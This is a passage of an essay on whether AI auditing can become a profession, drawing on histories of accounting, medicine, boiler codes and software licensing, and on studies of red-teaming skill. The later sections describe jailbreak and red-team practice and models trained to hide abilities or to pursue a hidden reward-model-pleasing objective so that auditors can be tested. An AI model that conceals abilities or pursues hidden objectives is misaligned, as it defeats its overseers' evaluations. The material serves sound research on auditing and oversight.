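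Practitioners have also extended the general method to companies' environmental and social reports, with help from IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021). *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's accountancy institute, ICPAK, attributes inconsistent work to a lack of specific guidance on sustainability topics, and gives this as a reason for ISSA 5000, a separate sustainability standard. Brown cites sustainability as proof that the profession can extend its method to new subjects. It did so here, but the same history suggests that a general method produces uneven audits until there is agreed content for the new subject.

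### Comfort without knowledge

Michael Power's criticism of auditing explains how audits might go ahead even when nobody can measure what matters. Verma and colleagues quote his description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, auditors and clients together create the records and indicators that the auditors then check. Even if an auditor is careful and honest, her readers may learn very little about what worried them. Verma and colleagues pair Power with Brian Pentland, who wrote that auditing turns something untrustworthy into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with".

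The developer in the example could easily get an audit like this. The auditor cannot establish what the model can do, but she can establish that the developer has a cyber-risk policy, that a committee met every month and that someone signed the record of each test. Her opinion on those points might be entirely correct. The hospital's managers, who do not read the details, feel better about buying the model, and next year the developer writes its policy with the auditor in mind. The parts of the European platform audits that Brown says went well seem uncomfortably close to this.

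Defenders of the method can reply that the IAASB's rules guard against this problem by requiring the auditor's report to identify the criteria, summarise the work, and make clear when it covers less than readers might assume. But the auditor decides whether the criteria are suitable, usually while the client is paying her, and Power argues, in part, that such judgments drift towards what an auditor can check.

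A better reply is that only some audits give comfort without knowledge, and we can check which ones do. An audit produces knowledge about a subject if the subject could have failed it and an outsider could discover the auditor's mistakes. The 300 attempts meet the first condition because the model could have broken in. They meet the second if the auditor publishes her criteria and counts and another evaluator can repeat the test. A committee could also fail an audit of its minutes, but that would show a problem with the committee, not the model. Power's argument is then a reason to ask what each audit could have found, which is a hard question for many of them.

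### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City codified an AI audit in Local Law 144, enacted in 2021. The law forbids employers to use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers must post a summary of the results, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains what an audit has to contain.

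For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. A category's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest category's rate. If a tool passes 24 of 80 women and 40 of 100 men, the rates are 0.30 and 0.40, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. When it proposed the rule, DCWP (2022) described the calculation as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection, under which agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It requires an employer whose tool scores 0.75 only to publish the figure, though anti-discrimination laws still apply.

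The ratio does not reflect sample size. It would also be 0.75 for 240 of 800 women and 400 of 1,000 men. With the smaller numbers, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six even if the tool treated men and women alike, while with the larger numbers it would almost never occur by chance. DCWP does not require statistical significance. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates, and choosing them by lottery would usually give a ratio close to 1. The required calculation excludes age and disability, and the auditor may drop any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

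Pooling data causes a subtler problem. DCWP allows an audit to combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. In this invented case the tool is harder on women at both companies, and the combined audit shows perfect parity, because more of the men had applied to the company that rejects nearly everyone:

| | Men passed | Women passed | Women's impact ratio |
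|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 25 of 50 | 24 of 60 | 0.80 |
| Employer B | 15 of 150 | 4 of 80 | 0.50 |
| Combined | 40 of 200 | 28 of 140 | 1.00 |

The city prescribed the calculation but left most of the auditing unspecified. DCWP bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but it keeps no list of approved auditors. It set no requirements for test data, to leave room for best practices in a "rapidly developing field". In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, complained that the law defined the ratio but not the procedures for determining whether an auditor had done the job adequately.

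This is nearly the opposite of what Brown's account suggests. The technical measure was old and settled, and the missing part was a method accountants already had. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 would have had to consider whether the data were good enough and whether a ratio of 1.00 might mislead readers. The law's weaknesses therefore support his case, but only partly, because IAASB presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless something suggests otherwise, and an auditor needs some statistics to notice when something does.

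Compliance was low from the start. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that searches and tips had found published results from only five companies after enforcement began. One reason may be the narrow definition of a covered tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies to an employer that relies solely on the tool's output, weighs it above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that gives the tool and the interview equal weight is not covered, so someone who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law.

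In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The department agreed to most of the recommendations.

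The gap between one and 17 bears on the reply to Power. The Comptroller's staff could find what DCWP had missed because the law specifies what employers must post, and to that extent codification made mistakes visible. But they were checking compliance with the law, and a company could satisfy every item while its tool turned away good candidates. Written procedure did not help much inside DCWP either. The department had an enforcement workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller it used neither when it judged possible violations. Penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day fall on employers, and careless auditors can't be struck from an approved list because there isn't one.

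## The case that professions write standards before their science is settled

New York City wrote rules for auditing hiring tools before anyone had agreed how to do the audits. The rules have achieved little so far, but some people argue that professions usually write codes of practice before they have a theory to justify them, and that the codes help to produce the theory. People who follow the same written procedure keep comparable records, notice when the procedure fails and argue about how to change it. If this is right, the immaturity of AI evaluation is a weak reason to delay writing standards, because a critic could have made the same complaint about accounting in 1917 or medicine in 1900.

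The histories of financial auditing, medicine and steam boilers seem to support the claim. Software engineering seems to be a counterexample, because the largest society of computing professionals refused to support licensing, saying the field was not ready.

### Auditing without a theory

The United States had fewer than 250 certified public accountants in 1900, and by 1920 its states had issued more than 5,000 certificates. Banks were lending on balance sheets that accountants had certified. The Federal Trade Commission wanted those audits to follow a common standard, so it asked the American Institute of Accountants for a memorandum on how to carry them out. The Federal Reserve Board published the result, *Approved methods for the preparation of balance sheet statements* (1917), in April of that year as "a tentative proposal" and sent it to bankers for criticism.

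The memorandum set out the steps of an audit, but accountants had no agreed way to decide how many entries to check at each step. Their institute did not formally accept statistical sampling until 1962. Accountants had not settled how companies should calculate their figures either. In a March 1934 release held by the SEC Historical Society, the institute protested against the imposition of uniform accounting methods.

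The institute revised the guidance in 1929 and 1936, but auditors still rarely watched a client count its stock. They accepted written statements of the quantity and argued that they were not qualified to identify or measure the goods.

In December 1938 a fraud that auditors had missed came to light at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. The company's president had invented a crude-drug department, and according to TIME's *Price, Water-house Pays* he always kept its sales and inventory papers in excellent order. One of the auditors called it "the best-run department in the business." The drugs were supposedly in Canada with five suppliers, whose letters to the auditors confirmed the stock. According to Henselmann and Hofmann's *McKesson & Robbins (1938)*, fictitious inventories and customer debts made up more than 20% of the assets the company reported at the end of 1937.

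The institute reacted within months. Its governing council adopted a committee's report in May 1939, the annual meeting approved a modified version in September, and *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1939) went out to members in October. Auditors now had to attend the stock count and write to the client's debtors, wherever that was practicable and reasonable. By November 1943 the institute had issued at least 19 *Statements on Auditing Procedure*, including one that amended the 1939 rules and another on counting stock in wartime.

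Robert Mautz and Hussein Sharaf published the first sustained theory of auditing, *The Philosophy of Auditing*, in 1961. It proposed tentative postulates and analysed concepts such as evidence, due care and independence. By then American auditors had been using written procedures for 44 years.

The historical claim therefore holds for auditing, but it is less clear that the codes produced the theory. Criticism and one large fraud drove most of the changes, and Mautz and Sharaf largely organised ideas that practitioners already used. The 1939 rules did not need a theory, because a visit to Canada would have shown that the drugs did not exist.

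A similar rule for AI auditors might require them to run some tests on the model themselves, even if the developer's records look good. The comparison is limited, though, because seeing a model fail a test does not establish that it lacks the ability, whereas finding an empty warehouse does establish that the stock is missing.

### Licensing doctors before controlled trials

American states licensed doctors when much medical treatment had no good evidence behind it. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court upheld a state law under which the board of health had refused a licence to a practising physician. He belonged to the "eclectic" school, which favoured botanical remedies, and the board did not accept his diploma. No controlled trial had compared his remedies with those the board's members used.

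In the 1890s, New York had separate examining boards for regular, homeopathic and eclectic physicians. Candidates answered the same questions in subjects such as anatomy, but the board of their chosen school set the questions on treatment, which had to fit its doctrine. An examination for AI auditors could use the same design, with a common paper on statistics and independence and separate papers on disputed test methods. But agreement among examiners would not show that a method works. The homeopathic examiners presumably agreed on the correct answers, even though their remedies did not work.

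The Flexner Report of 1910 changed medical education more than any licensing law had. Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical degree, visited 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada for the Carnegie Foundation. He judged them by their entrance requirements, laboratories, teaching staff, finances and access to hospital patients. None of this required him to know which treatments worked. The number of schools had already begun to fall, and it dropped sharply over the next two decades. Five of the seven Black medical schools were among those that closed.

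Controlled trials became routine long after the Flexner Report. Britain's Medical Research Council published its randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948, nearly 40 years after the report, and in 1962 the United States began to require controlled evidence that new drugs worked. Better-equipped schools may have helped to train the people who ran such trials, but the long gap makes it hard to credit the report with the method.

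Meanwhile, the reformed schools could also teach mistaken treatments more efficiently. Flexner's model was Johns Hopkins, where the surgeon William Halsted had popularised the radical mastectomy, which removed the breast, the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes. Surgeons performed it on women with breast cancer for much of the twentieth century. Randomised trials that began in the 1970s found that women lived just as long after less extensive operations. A board in 1930 could have confirmed that a surgeon was well trained in the operation, but it could not have known that her patients didn't need it.

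### Boilers that burst

James Watt kept his steam engines at low pressure because he thought high pressure too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines for factories and riverboats, and their boilers often exploded. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells this history in a paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers added steam-release valves and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. According to Leveson, these fixes failed partly because engineers did not understand how steam forms in a boiler until well after 1850.

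The US Congress regulated steamboats before the causes of boiler explosions were understood. The Steamboat Act of 1852 created an inspection service and set new requirements for engineers and safety equipment. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) recounts that the Treasury Department also used the service to promote the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which used an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn the engineer of danger. A steamboat captain who had watched another boat explode in New Orleans wrote that he would happily stand over boilers fitted with the guard and defy anyone to blow them up. By 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of boats.

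The guard apparently did not work well. Engineers called it a "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery to it, while officials saw it as insurance against incompetent engineers. By the early 1860s it was gone. The guard is an awkward example for both sides of the argument. Bernhardt describes it as the direct product of a government-funded laboratory, so it did not come before the science, and it still failed on working boats despite expert backing and a published treatise.

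Private inspectors had more success. In Britain, the engineer William Fairbairn founded a public association to promote boiler safety, according to Electric Scotland. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, combined inspection with insurance. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs in Germany formed an inspection association after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, one of a family of organisations that now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices.

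These inspectors started work while people were still arguing about why boilers burst. *Boiler Explosions*, a collection of trade articles, includes one from March 1872 that refutes a theory blaming "explosive electricity". But the inspection companies were collecting cases. That same year Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, published short accounts of explosions that he had gathered as chief engineer of a British inspection company. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, an article from March 1881, cites Hartford's records of 170 American explosions in the previous year, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Hartford also sorted the explosions by industry and counted 47 in sawmills and other woodworking mills.

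No American state had a legal boiler code in the nineteenth century, according to *Engineering History* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. A five-person board then drafted a brief set of rules, which the state legislature endorsed. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, the rules limited cast-iron systems to a pressure of 25 pounds per square inch and gave guidelines for plugs and rivets. ASME issued its first national code, the 114-page 1914 edition, in 1915.

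The code dealt with what engineers did not know by adding a margin. In simplified form, its rule for a cylindrical boiler shell was:

*allowed pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness of the plate × efficiency of the seam) ÷ (radius of the shell × 5)*

Suppose a boiler has a radius of 30 inches and is made of half-inch steel plate that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with a seam 80% as strong as the plate. It should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, and dividing by five gives an allowed pressure of about 147. Engineers in 1914 had no working theory of how cracks spread through steel, and the factor of five covered cracks, bad workmanship, corrosion and anything they had not foreseen.

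An AI auditor could copy this factor of five by demanding evidence that a model succeeds less than 0.2% of the time instead of less than 1%, which would take about 1,500 failures in a row instead of 300. The larger test would protect her better against bad luck, but it would not help if the simulated networks were unlike real ones or if she had used the wrong prompts, because more attempts of the same kind would repeat the same error. The factor of five for boilers covered many kinds of error at once, and engineers could learn from boilers in use whether it was large enough.

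ASME says the code "spurred the growth of cooperation and research efforts among industrial groups." The society is praising its own work, but the claim is plausible because manufacturers who must all meet one rule have a shared reason to study it. The code may well have helped produce later science, though only after insurers had collected evidence about explosions for about half a century.

### The refusal to license software engineers

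Leveson also helped decide whether software engineering was ready for licensing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society had been working since 1993 to make the field a profession. Their joint projects included a code of ethics and a guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK). Around 1998 the Texas licensing board for engineers asked them for help with an examination.

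In May 1999 ACM's council declared that licensing was "premature" and would not solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 it withdrew from the joint committee that oversaw SWEBOK, because it thought the committee had become too closely associated with licensing. Communications of the ACM later explained that people would read a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce reliable software. The council thought the field too immature to give that assurance.

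The council had heard the argument that codes help a field mature. According to *Not Now, Not Like This* in Communications of the ACM, some members of its advisory panel hoped that starting to license engineers would itself advance the field. The council decided that the possible harm outweighed any benefit. "We do not have building codes for programs," the column noted, adding that much more research was needed before a test could protect the public.

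A task force that Leveson chaired with John Knight gave more practical reasons in Communications of the ACM's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*:

- The general part of the engineering examination covered subjects such as fluid mechanics, which most software engineers never use.
- Legal challenges from candidates had led the examiners to use only multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and several demonstrably incorrect ones. The task force doubted that anyone could test skill with safety-critical software in that format.
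- Examiners typically took three years to update an examination.
- Nobody had recorded an agreed, comprehensive body of knowledge for safety-critical software.
- Most states exempted engineers who worked for companies, so the law would have missed nearly everyone who wrote such software.

Not everyone in ACM agreed. In 2000 Notkin wrote in the *SIGSOFT Annual Report* that the leaders and members of ACM's software engineering group were divided on the question. Cem Kaner, a software professor and lawyer who had sat on the task force, firmly opposed it. In *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* (2003), he warned that courts would use SWEBOK as the standard in malpractice suits if it became the basis for a licence. Like the two-day minimum in the earlier example, it would protect those who followed it, while an engineer who used a better method that conflicted with it would risk harsh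 criticism. He added that only about 340 people had voted on the draft, and that some of them stood to earn money from training courses. The developer and author Martin Fowler agreed with him that the industry was not mature enough for a body of knowledge of this kind.

Licensing went ahead without ACM. Ten state boards supported a new examination, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, and the next step was a study of what practitioners did and needed to know. NCEES, the council that writes licensing examinations for American engineers, first offered the examination in 2013. It attracted 81 candidates in its first five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019. NSPE (2018), the engineers' professional society, reported that 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. An NCEES official said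 it was hard to get people to take an examination when the state boards did not regulate the work.

This history doesn't show that ACM's council was right about the science. The examination failed because almost nobody needed to pass it, and 81 candidates are far too few to determine whether engineers who passed wrote safer software than those who failed or never took it.

SWEBOK survived as guidance. The 2004 edition had ten areas of knowledge and version 3, approved in late 2013, had 15, according to the encyclopedia entry *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge*. Version 4, published in October 2024, has 18. The editors also added agile development to several areas, which partly answers Kaner's complaint that the early drafts favoured heavy documentation. Software security did not get its own area until version 4, long after security failures had become a familiar problem. The IEEE Computer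 Society's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)* page lists minor revisions in September 2025, and a version 5 is planned.

According to IEEE's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)*, the project's advisory board defined "generally accepted" knowledge as what belongs in the study material for a licensing examination that a graduate could pass after four years of work. The definition has outlasted its purpose, since American engineers no longer have such an examination in software.

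### Conduct, procedure and technical content

Most of the early codes covered practitioners' conduct or procedures and did not address the science. Auditors had to count stock, doctors had to attend a school with a laboratory, and boiler owners had to let an inspector in. These rules did not depend on the disputed questions, so people could write them early. Of the two codes with the most technical content, the Treasury's adopted the Evans guard within a few years of its invention and the guard failed, whereas ASME wrote its formulas after decades of inspections and they lasted.

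This fits the earlier conclusion that a duty to report every submission is readier for enforcement than any particular test of a model. It also weakens history as a general answer to the immaturity objection, because the accountants' example shows only that a field can write their kind of standard without a theory. But a few cases cannot establish a general rule, and the division has exceptions. New York's common exam for doctors covered real science, on which the rival schools agreed.

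The Evans guard also shows why officials may misjudge which technical methods are ready. An AI regulator prescribing a test today would probably choose one with a published paper, a respected laboratory and expert support, and the guard had the equivalent of all three. The engineers who had to use the guard discovered its faults, and the Treasury took years to give way. A rule that lets auditors report that a prescribed test is not working, and use another in the meantime, would reduce the harm from such mistakes.

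### The codes that disappeared

Anyone who studies how today's professions began will mostly find codes that succeeded. The failures are harder to find. Bernhardt reconstructed the history of the safety guard largely from government correspondence, much of which had sat unexamined in the National Archives for about 150 years. The software examination is better documented, but few people know about it. NCEES had earlier discontinued its examinations in aeronautical, manufacturing and ceramic engineering, though low demand for an examination does not mean its contents were wrong.

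Looking only at professions that survived could greatly overstate how often early codes succeed. Suppose ten professions flourish today, and nine of them wrote codes before they had a theory. If another 90 occupations also wrote early codes and then faded or abandoned them, only nine of the 99 early codes succeeded, or about 9%. Nobody seems to have counted the real numbers, so history can show that early codification is possible but not that it is likely to work.

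How much harm a failed standard does matters as well as how often standards fail. The software examination did little harm because it was optional in practice and few people took it. Abandoning a voluntary guide to testing AI models would probably do about as little. The Evans guard did more harm, since the government put it on working boats and some people presumably trusted it. These cases favour trying out codes as guidance first, as American auditors did in 1917.

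### Whether failures come to light

Early codes in these fields had a chance to improve because some of their failures were impossible to hide. Boilers were the clearest case, since investigators could usually tell whose boiler had burst and sometimes why. Explosions were also so frequent that if a new rule had cut the 170 American explosions in Hartford's records to 85 the following year, nobody would have put the change down to chance. An insurer could compare the boilers it inspected with those it didn't, and it lost money when it passed a bad one.

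Financial auditing had a weaker signal of its errors. McKesson & Robbins hired its auditors in 1925, but the company's fraud surfaced only in 1938. A company with false accounts may recover or quietly close, and then nobody learns that the audit was wrong. Regulators now inspect samples of audits partly because many bad audits would never be exposed by a bankruptcy.

In medicine, practitioners can draw the wrong conclusions even when they see many outcomes. Doctors saw their patients live or die, yet William Osler's textbook, a standard work in American medicine from 1892, still recommended bleeding some patients with pneumonia. Many pneumonia patients recovered whether or not anyone bled them, so a doctor who bled them saw recoveries and wrongly credited the bleeding. Only a comparison with similar patients who had not been bled could correct him.

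An AI auditor is in a position much like Osler's. If she gives a favourable opinion and no attack follows, her opinion may have been right, or nobody may have tried. If an attacker steals data unnoticed, she learns nothing from it. If someone uses the model to break into a network a year later, he will probably have used a different harness, so she can argue that her opinion was correct for the conditions she tested.

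There are also few audits of frontier models. Suppose auditors issue 20 favourable opinions a year, 10% of them are wrong, and every error eventually comes to light, which is a generous assumption. A new standard then halves the error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 430 opinions under each standard, which would take more than 40 years to collect.

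Some failures are so visible that people learn from them immediately. Within months of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, developers promised embedded evaluators. Accounting similarly changed its rules soon after the McKesson & Robbins fraud. But one failure helps most when it points to an obvious remedy, as it did when McKesson & Robbins's drug stocks in Canada turned out not to exist. A single failure is much less useful for judging whether two days of elicitation are enough.

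Koivula and Tlaie want governments and companies to set up AI assessors before the first disaster, and cite the TÜV as their model. But the TÜV began in response to a boiler explosion, decades after such explosions had started. Its founders knew what they were trying to prevent and could see whether they were succeeding. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge a related difficulty with using insurance as an incentive for assessment. Insurers may struggle to price the risks of AI, which may be systemic and global, while those of cars, for example, are more local.

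Their proposal can still be right. If the first disaster could be very large, waiting to learn from it is a bad plan, and assessors already in place could at least investigate smaller failures. But they would have to create some of their own feedback. A developer could train a model to hide an ability and see whether auditors find it, much as a manufacturer can burst a boiler on purpose. That would test the auditors against a known answer, but only for the kinds of hiding the developer had thought of.

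## The case that the central skills are tacit

A developer can test an auditor by planting a hidden ability in a model and seeing whether she finds it, but an auditor who succeeds may be unable to explain how she did it. Accountants could easily write a rule requiring auditors to attend a stock count. If finding out what a model can do is more like recognising a face, the early codes of other professions are a poor guide to AI auditing, and a textbook might leave out the most important part of the job.

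### Knowledge that people don't write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea of tacit knowledge famous in the 1950s and 1960s, writing that "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who tips to one side stays upright by steering toward that side, and at twice the speed, the same tilt requires a curve only a quarter as sharp. Almost no cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

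In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none of them succeeded using published articles alone, and that those who got a laser working had been in contact with someone who already had one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins separated three kinds of tacit knowledge according to why people have not put it into words.

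| Kind | Why it goes unsaid | Invented example from an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Someone could explain it, but keeps it secret or doesn't realise that others lack it | Knowing that a crashed harness can look like a failed attack in the summary |
| Somatic | It depends on what a person's brain and body have learned to do | Sensing from a few replies that a model is close to succeeding |
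| Collective | It belongs to a group and changes with it, so people learn it by taking part | Knowing what a hospital's staff would regard as serious harm |

Relational knowledge stops being tacit once somebody writes it down. Somatic knowledge takes practice, although Collins thought a machine might acquire the same ability in its own way. He considered collective knowledge the hardest to capture, because a written version becomes outdated as the group changes.

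Other things can also easily be mistaken for tacit knowledge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a study of how people judge which of two pieces of work is better, uses the term for cases in which people agree on something but struggle to put it into words. The study found parts of people's judgments that it could not reduce to explicit criteria, but called them only "gaps" because ruling out some other explanations does not prove that the rest is tacit knowledge. An auditor's unexplained hunch could likewise come from skill, habit or luck.

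In a less flattering account, a 1970 study of university hospitals, the French sociologists Jamous and Peloille argued that an occupation mixes technicality, the part of its work that people can reduce to rules and teach, with indetermination, the part that practitioners attribute to talent or experience. Professions depend on a high proportion of indetermination. Managers or cheaper workers could take over if doctors could write down everything they do, though patients would have little reason to trust doctors if none of their work could be written down. Professional judgment can still be real, but practitioners gain from exaggerating it, so some caution is warranted when red-teamers describe their work as a craft.

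### Knowing where to probe

An auditor can't try every possible prompt, so she has to choose which ones to try. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. Twenty treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space, and one of them called it "a very hard exploration problem". The other two treated it as classification, in which testers decide beforehand what counts as harmful and check the model's answers against those labels.

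Searching is harder to test in an exam than classifying, because nobody has a list of everything the searcher should have found, but an open-ended task doesn't have to be tacit. The interviewees who described it as a search also had explicit measures for it, such as the share of prompts that succeed and how much of the space they cover. The sample was also not very representative of professional auditors. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 people in industry the researchers invited agreed to take part.

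Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, give the strongest evidence that auditing is a craft. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, they interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave, including research scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewers asked people to share their screens and demonstrate, because a skill is often easier to show than to describe. Several interviewees compared the work to magic or alchemy, and Inie and colleagues concluded that the work depends on "tacit and experiential knowledge".

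Yet the same researchers sorted what they saw into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, and they report that later classifications by others largely overlap with theirs. So much of the alchemy was relational knowledge that nobody had written down yet. Readers could not learn from the list which technique to try on a new model, and some techniques stopped working from week to week during the interviews.

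People without the craft can also find failures. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 participants in which people without special training got past models' safeguards, though those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists earlier manual exercises that used crowdworkers or members of the public, and at least one that had 1,000 or more red-teamers.

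However, a novice who gets the model to break into a network has disproved the developer's claim despite her inexperience. If she fails, she has established very little, because a better tester might have succeeded. An auditor's skill therefore matters most for favourable opinions, which are the ones a hospital or an insurer will rely on.

Microsoft's red team has more professional experience than most of the people in these studies. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe over 80 operations the team had conducted by October 2024. They think people must still set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm. They found that a language model could judge whether a reply contained hate speech but was less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team turned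 to outside experts.

This is an experienced team's account of its own work, with no comparison group, and Jamous and Peloille would expect such a team to emphasise its judgment. But the team has also written down much of what it does. It records each attack in a standard scheme that covers the system attacked, the person the team is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the impact. With specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine, it was also drafting guidelines for testing how a chatbot responds to someone in distress, including examples of acceptable and risky behaviour. That task seems to require as much human sensitivity as any in red-teaming, yet Microsoft still thought parts of it were worth writing down. For similar reasons, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) offers a bank of questions to guide red-teamers.

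### Knowing what a failure means

If the model in the earlier example fails 300 times, the auditor has to decide whether the model lacked the ability or the test held it back. Suppose another evaluator builds a better harness and records 12 successes in 300 attempts on the same networks. Her result suggests a success rate of about 4%, well above the auditor's 1% limit. The auditor with the weaker harness would have supported the developer's claim.

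According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that changes in elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks much more than changes of model version did. Apollo Research similarly observed that models that fail without tools often succeed with better support. *Frontier Lag* adds that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about a test set-up unless it says how the testers elicited those abilities.

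METR's finding shows that elicitation matters, but not that it is tacit. A harness is software, and an evaluator can copy a better one without understanding why it works. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also sets out a method for studying elicitation, so that testers are less likely to underestimate a model. If a tacit part remains, it is probably the ability to suspect that the harness is limiting the model before anyone has built a better one.

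Failures can also mislead in the other direction. Microsoft's team traced a security hole in one AI video application to an outdated piece of ordinary software. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, Bullwinkel and colleagues note, the tester may not know how likely that is to happen again or why it happened. She can estimate the likelihood by repeating the prompt, as the team did 50 times for each prompt in a test for gender bias, but nobody has a comparable routine for finding the cause.

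### Knowing when to stop

Statistics offers a partial rule for when to stop testing. Suppose an evaluator has tried 200 probes, and six kinds of failure have each turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next probe reveals a new kind is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. She could decide in advance to stop when this estimate falls below 1%.

The estimate assumes that her next probe will be like the earlier ones. An experienced evaluator may realise that her whole approach is no longer productive and switch to a different one, a decision she cannot make from a count of past failures. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, a newsletter article, recommends that evaluators do as security testers do and agree on the purpose, scope and limits of a test before starting. Everyone then knows when the work ends, but not whether enough has been done.

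In practice, someone other than the evaluator often decides when testing stops. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming in China or worked closely with it. One recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. SecureBio stopped testing OpenAI's model after four days because its access ended. Evaluators may therefore get few chances to use whatever skill they have at judging when to stop.

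### Teaching by supervised practice

Even if part of the skill is tacit, people can pass it on without writing it down, as surgeons do. William Halsted helped establish surgical residency in America, in which trainees operate under supervision and take on harder cases over several years. Evaluators could train in much the same way.

But his trainees spread both his skill and his mistaken operation. An apprentice learns what the master does, including the parts that don't work, and if neither can explain the method, an outsider will have a harder time finding the error.

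AI auditing also has few experienced practitioners to learn from. More than half of Ren and colleagues' participants had under a year of red-teaming experience, and the most experienced had four years. Thirteen of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees had done it for one or two years, and many of the others for a few months. Companies often do this work in private, which is one reason Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed people instead of watching them. The embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI could become a place to train auditors, but a six-week exercise leaves little time for that.

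*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the shortage will last because few people combine the four qualities needed to write test questions that separate the strongest models: expertise in a subject, judgment that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI fails, and skill in designing tests. If one practitioner in ten had each quality and the four were unrelated, one in 10,000 would have them all, or about one of the 12,500 people DSIT estimates work in British AI assurance. The real shortage is surely less severe, because people who have one of these qualities are more likely to have another, and an audit team can divide them among its members. The argument is therefore more worrying for a scheme that licenses individuals than for one that assesses teams.

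Trainees would also lack feedback, since an auditor who overlooks an ability may never find out. They would learn faster by auditing models whose hidden abilities their supervisors already knew, and examiners could use such models to test trainees.

### Examining what people can do

Driving examiners assess candidates by watching them drive, rather than asking them to explain how they judge a gap in traffic. Computer security has a similar examination, the OSCP, in which candidates have almost 24 hours to break into machines on a practice network and another 24 to write a report. It is fairly easy to mark, because a candidate either gets into a machine or doesn't. An auditor's report that a model lacks an ability is harder to mark, unless the examiner already knows whether the model has that ability.

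Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a test of this kind in 2025, which they called an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it predicted would score well with reward models, even where those models make mistakes. Reward models are programs that rate a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and their methods included searching the data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

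The game avoids the problem with the exam question about days of elicitation. An examiner who knows the hidden objective can mark the answer even if the field hasn't agreed on a method, so a candidate who spends two days on elicitation and one who spends forty can both pass.

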